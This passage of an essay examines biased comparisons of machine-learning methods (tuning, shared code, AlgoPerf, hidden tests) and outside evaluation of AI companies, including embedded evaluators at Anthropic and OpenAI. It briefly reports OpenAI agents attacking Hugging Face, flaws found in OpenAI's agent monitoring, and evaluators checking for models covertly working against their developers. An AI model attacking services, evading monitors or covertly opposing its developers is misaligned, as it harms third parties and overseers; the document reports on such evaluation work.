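To define a trustworthy search, Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon who wants to mislead a reader. The demon can choose the search ranges and random seeds, repeat the search and delete unwanted results, as long as the expected computing time is no more than t. Let p be the claim "method J beats method K". A procedure is safe against the demon if:

not (◇_t B(p) and ◇_t B(not p))

However the demon uses the time available, a safe procedure never lets it choose which of two opposite conclusions the reader reaches. Honest researchers face the same choices, so the rule also protects against misleading the reader by accident.

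One safe procedure runs R separate searches of K random trials each and draws a conclusion only if all R agree. Cooper and colleagues proved that this works if:

R ≥ √(t × e^(γK) / K)

The number γ limits how much the allowed search ranges can differ. For example, if time is counted in trials, with K = 20, γ = 0.1 and a demon who can run 2,000 trials, the formula requires 28 searches, or 560 trials. That is fewer than the demon's 2,000 trials but 28 times as many as a single search uses. With γ = 1, the formula requires hundreds of thousands of searches.

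The guarantee therefore covers only small differences between search ranges, not the original disagreement over Adam, where one search fixed ε and the other varied it. It also ensures only consistency, so a safe procedure can still reach the wrong conclusion.

In practice, Cooper and colleagues used a looser version. They ran 200 trials for each optimizer and repeatedly drew small samples from those trials. In 79 percent of the draws, most of the sample supported the conclusion that SGD was no better than Adam. A reader would accept that conclusion at a threshold of 75 percent agreement but conclude nothing at 80 percent. Cooper and colleagues recommend that researchers at least state and justify their search ranges.

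### Shared code

Even with good settings, two programs for the same method can perform very differently. Liao and colleagues describe a comparison of published programs for TRPO, a reinforcement learning method. On one simulated task, the best program averaged a reward of nearly 2,000 and another averaged 500. An inventor who happened to pick the second as a baseline could have reported a nearly fourfold gain with a method no better than TRPO.

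Scoring code varies too. BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, can change by up to 1.8 points depending on how researchers prepare the text, while the top two systems on one data set were 0.14 points apart. Using the same code for every method removes such differences, but an error in that code can still favour one method, as the DeepSpeed bug did.

### AlgoPerf

AlgoPerf, a competition for training algorithms, combines several of the checks. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (Dahl and colleagues, 2023) describes the test, and *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results. Each entry had to train networks for eight tasks, including translation, speech recognition and reconstructing MRI scans. The score depended on how quickly the networks reached a set level of performance on identical machines.

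Entrants could change the training algorithm but not the network or the task. In the main contest, they submitted either a search range for hyperparameters or a list of five settings, which had to be the same for every task. The organisers ran five trials per task and recorded the fastest successful one. They repeated this five times with new random seeds and took the median, so that one lucky search could not decide the result.

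These rules remove much of the unfairness of equal trials. Entrants choose where to search because they know their own method best, and a method that needs a very wide search range is at a disadvantage because it wastes some of its five trials. A second contest allowed no outside tuning. An entry could use fixed settings or tune itself during training, but any time spent tuning counted towards its total time.

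The baseline was NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW that the organisers had tuned for each contest. Five of the ten entries in the main contest beat its overall score, shortening training time by an average of 28, 27, 11, 11 and 3 percent. The winner, Distributed Shampoo, was therefore about 1.39 times as fast as the baseline. This is close to the maximum of 1.4 that Wen and colleagues found for language models and well below the twofold speed-ups that many inventors of optimizers had claimed. In the second contest, only one of five entries beat the baseline, by 8 percent.

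The other half of the entries in the main contest lost to a well-tuned older method, even though the teams that entered them had chosen the settings or search ranges. The count depends partly on the scoring rule. Eight of the ten beat the baseline by average training time, but that measure only weakly penalizes failing a task. CASPR Adaptive ranked third on it with valid results on only four of the eight tasks.

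The shared code took a lot of work. Entrants could use either of two software frameworks, JAX and PyTorch, whose default settings differed in ways that affected training. One had a much faster routine for a speech task, and the organisers had to write a similar routine for the other. After these corrections, the speed differences on individual tasks were mostly within 12 percent and averaged about 2 percent in JAX's favour across the eight tasks. Both winners used PyTorch and both baselines used JAX, so the remaining differences probably did not cause the winners' leads.

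Some of the organisers had a stake in the results. Several of the Google researchers who wrote the analysis also submitted the entries that came third and fifth, and another of its authors belonged to the winning team. MLCommons' *AlgoPerf*, the official results page, says that some submissions were ineligible for prize money, including those from the working group's chairs or their organisations. Outsiders can also check the results using the public code and training logs.

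### Neutral authors and fixed protocols

Neutral authors have no method of their own to favour. The best evidence that this matters is Buchka and colleagues' study, in which newer methods won 95 percent of comparisons by their inventors and 64 percent of neutral ones. But neutral authors still make choices that can affect the rankings. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), by Semenov and colleagues, ranked Mars above Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found the opposite.

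Besides the difference in batch size, Wen and colleagues point to the learning rates used for the larger models as a reason for the disagreement. In their searches, rates of 0.004 to 0.008 mostly worked best. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, which they carried over from smaller models and did not tune for some optimizers. This is one side's account, but it shows how a team with no preferred method can still underrate one.

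A protocol fixed in advance limits what anyone can change after seeing the scores. Boulesteix (2015), in *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research*, advises inventors to set criteria for choosing data sets, use every data set that meets them and report all the results. The final test should use data that nobody examined until the method was finished. Such a protocol mainly prevents an inventor from overrating the new method, but it can still specify a weak baseline.

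The evidence that fixed protocols work is thin, consisting mainly of the registered SMOTE study and NEMO, the cancer method that did well on a test its inventors had published beforehand. Boulesteix also argues that advice to authors is not enough, because inventors will keep exaggerating if journals reject sound studies for showing little improvement over old methods. Journals could reduce that pressure by accepting studies based on their protocols, before anyone knows the results. This would also help reduce selective publication, which no check within a single study can remove.

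### Hidden tests

In a competition with hidden tests, the organisers publish some data with answers and keep the rest of the answers secret. Teams usually get scores on one hidden part as they work, and the organisers use another part once, at the end, to choose the winner. If there is too little data for two hidden parts, the organisers can limit the number of submissions.

*Toward better benchmarking* (Boutros, Margolin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from biology. In the early 1980s, developers of methods for predicting protein shapes tested their own methods without hiding the answers, and their results led to a false belief that the problem was essentially solved. In 1994, a competition called CASP tested such methods on proteins whose shapes the entrants did not know, and the results were very different.

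Hidden tests may make less difference on large, popular benchmarks. Liao and colleagues report that studies of ImageNet, the Netflix Prize and more than 100 Kaggle competitions found little or no overfitting, even after years of testing on the same data. Most of these benchmarks involved sorting items into categories, so the finding may not hold for other tasks. But it suggests that in fields with large shared benchmarks, weak baselines usually matter more than reuse of the test set.

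Competitions also reward people for improving old methods. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reported that careful tuning of existing components produced some of the strongest results in a model-training contest. OpenAI itself reproduced every entry on the contest's record leaderboard, which guards against errors in the entrants' own scores. However, a competition needs a task with known answers and enough teams willing to enter. If nobody enters a strong old method, the contest will have a weak baseline too.

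### The cost of retuning and what small models can show

AlgoPerf used about 49,000 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each, or more than five and a half years on a single machine, even after the organisers cut the number of tuning trials from 20 to 5 to save money. The GAN and metric learning re-tests were also expensive, but a university or company could pay for them. A search with 20 full-length trials takes 20 times as much computation as one training run, which is impractical when a single run uses much of a company's computing capacity.

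Researchers therefore tune smaller models and extrapolate. Twenty trials that each use one hundredth of the full run's compute add only 20 percent to the compute needed. Researchers can refute a claimed twofold speed-up on a small model by re-testing it at that size. Tests at several sizes can show whether the gain grows or shrinks as models get larger.

These checks can't show how large the gain will be at a size nobody has tested. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the best optimizers' speed-up fell from about 1.4 times with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times with 1.2 billion. If it kept falling at the same rate for each doubling in size, it would disappear at roughly 2.5 billion parameters, but it could also level off at 1.1. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese language model, chose a variant of the Muon optimizer, so they presumably expected a benefit, but their choice doesn't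 show how the variant compares with a tuned AdamW.

The ranking of optimizers also depends on the amount of training text. Muon was the best optimizer in Wen and colleagues' tests with less text per parameter, but Soap and a third optimizer, Kron, did better at about 160 tokens per parameter or more. Stopping each run early also saves money, but it can give the wrong ranking because two optimizers sometimes switch places near the end of training, as the learning rate falls.

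Testing on fewer tasks has a similar problem. When Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the AlgoPerf scores using three tasks that require less compute, they could still pick out the weak entries, but the rankings changed substantially. Tests that use less compute are therefore more useful for rejecting poor methods than for choosing among good ones.

### Applying the checks inside an AI company

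A developer testing a new safety technique could reward a separate team for getting the best score from the baseline, with the same time and computing as the inventors. If the new technique steers a model through its activations, this team would work on plain instructions to the model. A third group would keep the final test hidden from both teams. No study seems to have tested this arrangement at an AI company. The evidence for it is indirect and comes from competitions such as the Netflix Prize, where people with a reason to improve plain matrix factorization found large gains that academics had missed.

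A company that compares its model with rivals in a table could spend as much effort getting good performance from the rivals' models as from its own. Its staff would still be more skilled with their own model, because they know it better. The company could let each rival supply the harness and settings for its own model, as AlgoPerf's entrants chose their own search ranges. It could also run every model in one standard harness and publish both sets of scores, as ARC Prize did for GPT-6 Astra. This would cost more than copying published scores, but far less than training a model.

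Neither check helps a reader who doubts the company itself. That reader needs someone outside the company to have enough access to re-run the test. If the test measures dangerous abilities, this includes access to the model without its production safeguards.

### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models and published the results that August. Each relaxed some of its outer safeguards so that the other's tests could run. This made testers less likely to mistake a blocked request for a lack of ability, and it showed that two competitors could arrange such access.

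Each company in the pilot used tests it had designed, often with its own models' failures in mind, and had less experience with the other's models. The pilot did not re-test either company's published scores, and was closer to the experiment in which Nießl and colleagues tried each method on its rival's test design. A difference between the companies' results could come from the models, the tests or the testers' skill.

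### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Outsiders had usually tested only the finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems that arose much earlier in development, like the one that led OpenAI's agents to attack the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do embedded evaluation itself.

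Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, had already each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a three-week trial in July and August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators found weaknesses in how OpenAI monitored its agents, which is good evidence that inside access can reveal faults. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the faults affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

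Anthropic announced better terms on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have desks, company computers and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can object to in public without revealing what they cover.

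Anthropic is planning three levels of access for evaluators. Only METR has the highest, and most others will get less. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report, is at the lowest level and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights after the review.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's work is the closest of the four to checking a developer's measurements.

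OpenAI gives each group of evaluators the access it thinks their task requires. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under defined access rules, with the right to say publicly what limited its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations but argued that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge because the evaluators do not have employee-level access. OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. Under the accord, OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

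These arrangements address the part of the advantage that comes from developers scoring their own models. An evaluator working alongside the developer's staff can learn which tools and settings they used and look for failures that a test of the finished model would miss. But the announced projects concern safety, and the companies have not presented them as re-tests of the model comparisons published at launch. The projects also don't guarantee that anyone will tune a strong baseline for a new safety technique.

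### Whether rivals and evaluators are neutral

A rival is not neutral in Boulesteix and Eugster's sense, because it gains if the other company's model looks weak or dangerous. This incentive can be useful in a stress test, where the tester should try hard to find failures, but it is a problem in a ranking. Two companies that test each other might also go easy on each other to avoid retaliation. Still, companies do not always report results that favor themselves. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 model behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models overall.

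Publishing both sides' results can cancel some of the bias. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI reported GPT-5.5 ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 by 3.7 points, while Anthropic reported Mythos 5 ahead by 4.6. If each company favoured its own model by the same amount, the fair estimate is the midpoint, a lead of about half a point for Mythos 5. This estimate is better than either company's alone, but it is rough because nobody knows whether the two biases were equal.

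Outside evaluators have a different conflict of interest. A developer chooses them and controls their access, so even an unpaid evaluator may not be invited back after publishing harsh findings. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's rules cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

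Critics think such rules don't go far enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, pointed to METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argued that the standards for financial auditors would probably require METR to withdraw for conflicts of interest. Anthropic published its terms a month later. They address part of his case by giving METR the right to publish, but they don't address his objection that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access whenever it chose.

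The allegiance effect in psychotherapy gives some support to the worry about social ties, since researchers' preferences predicted results even without a financial interest. But METR has a reputation to protect, and the trial at OpenAI found faults that the company then had to fix. A stronger arrangement would have a regulator or another independent body choose the evaluators, pay them from a common fund and guarantee their access. The developer could still demand redactions but could no longer replace an evaluator whose results it disliked.
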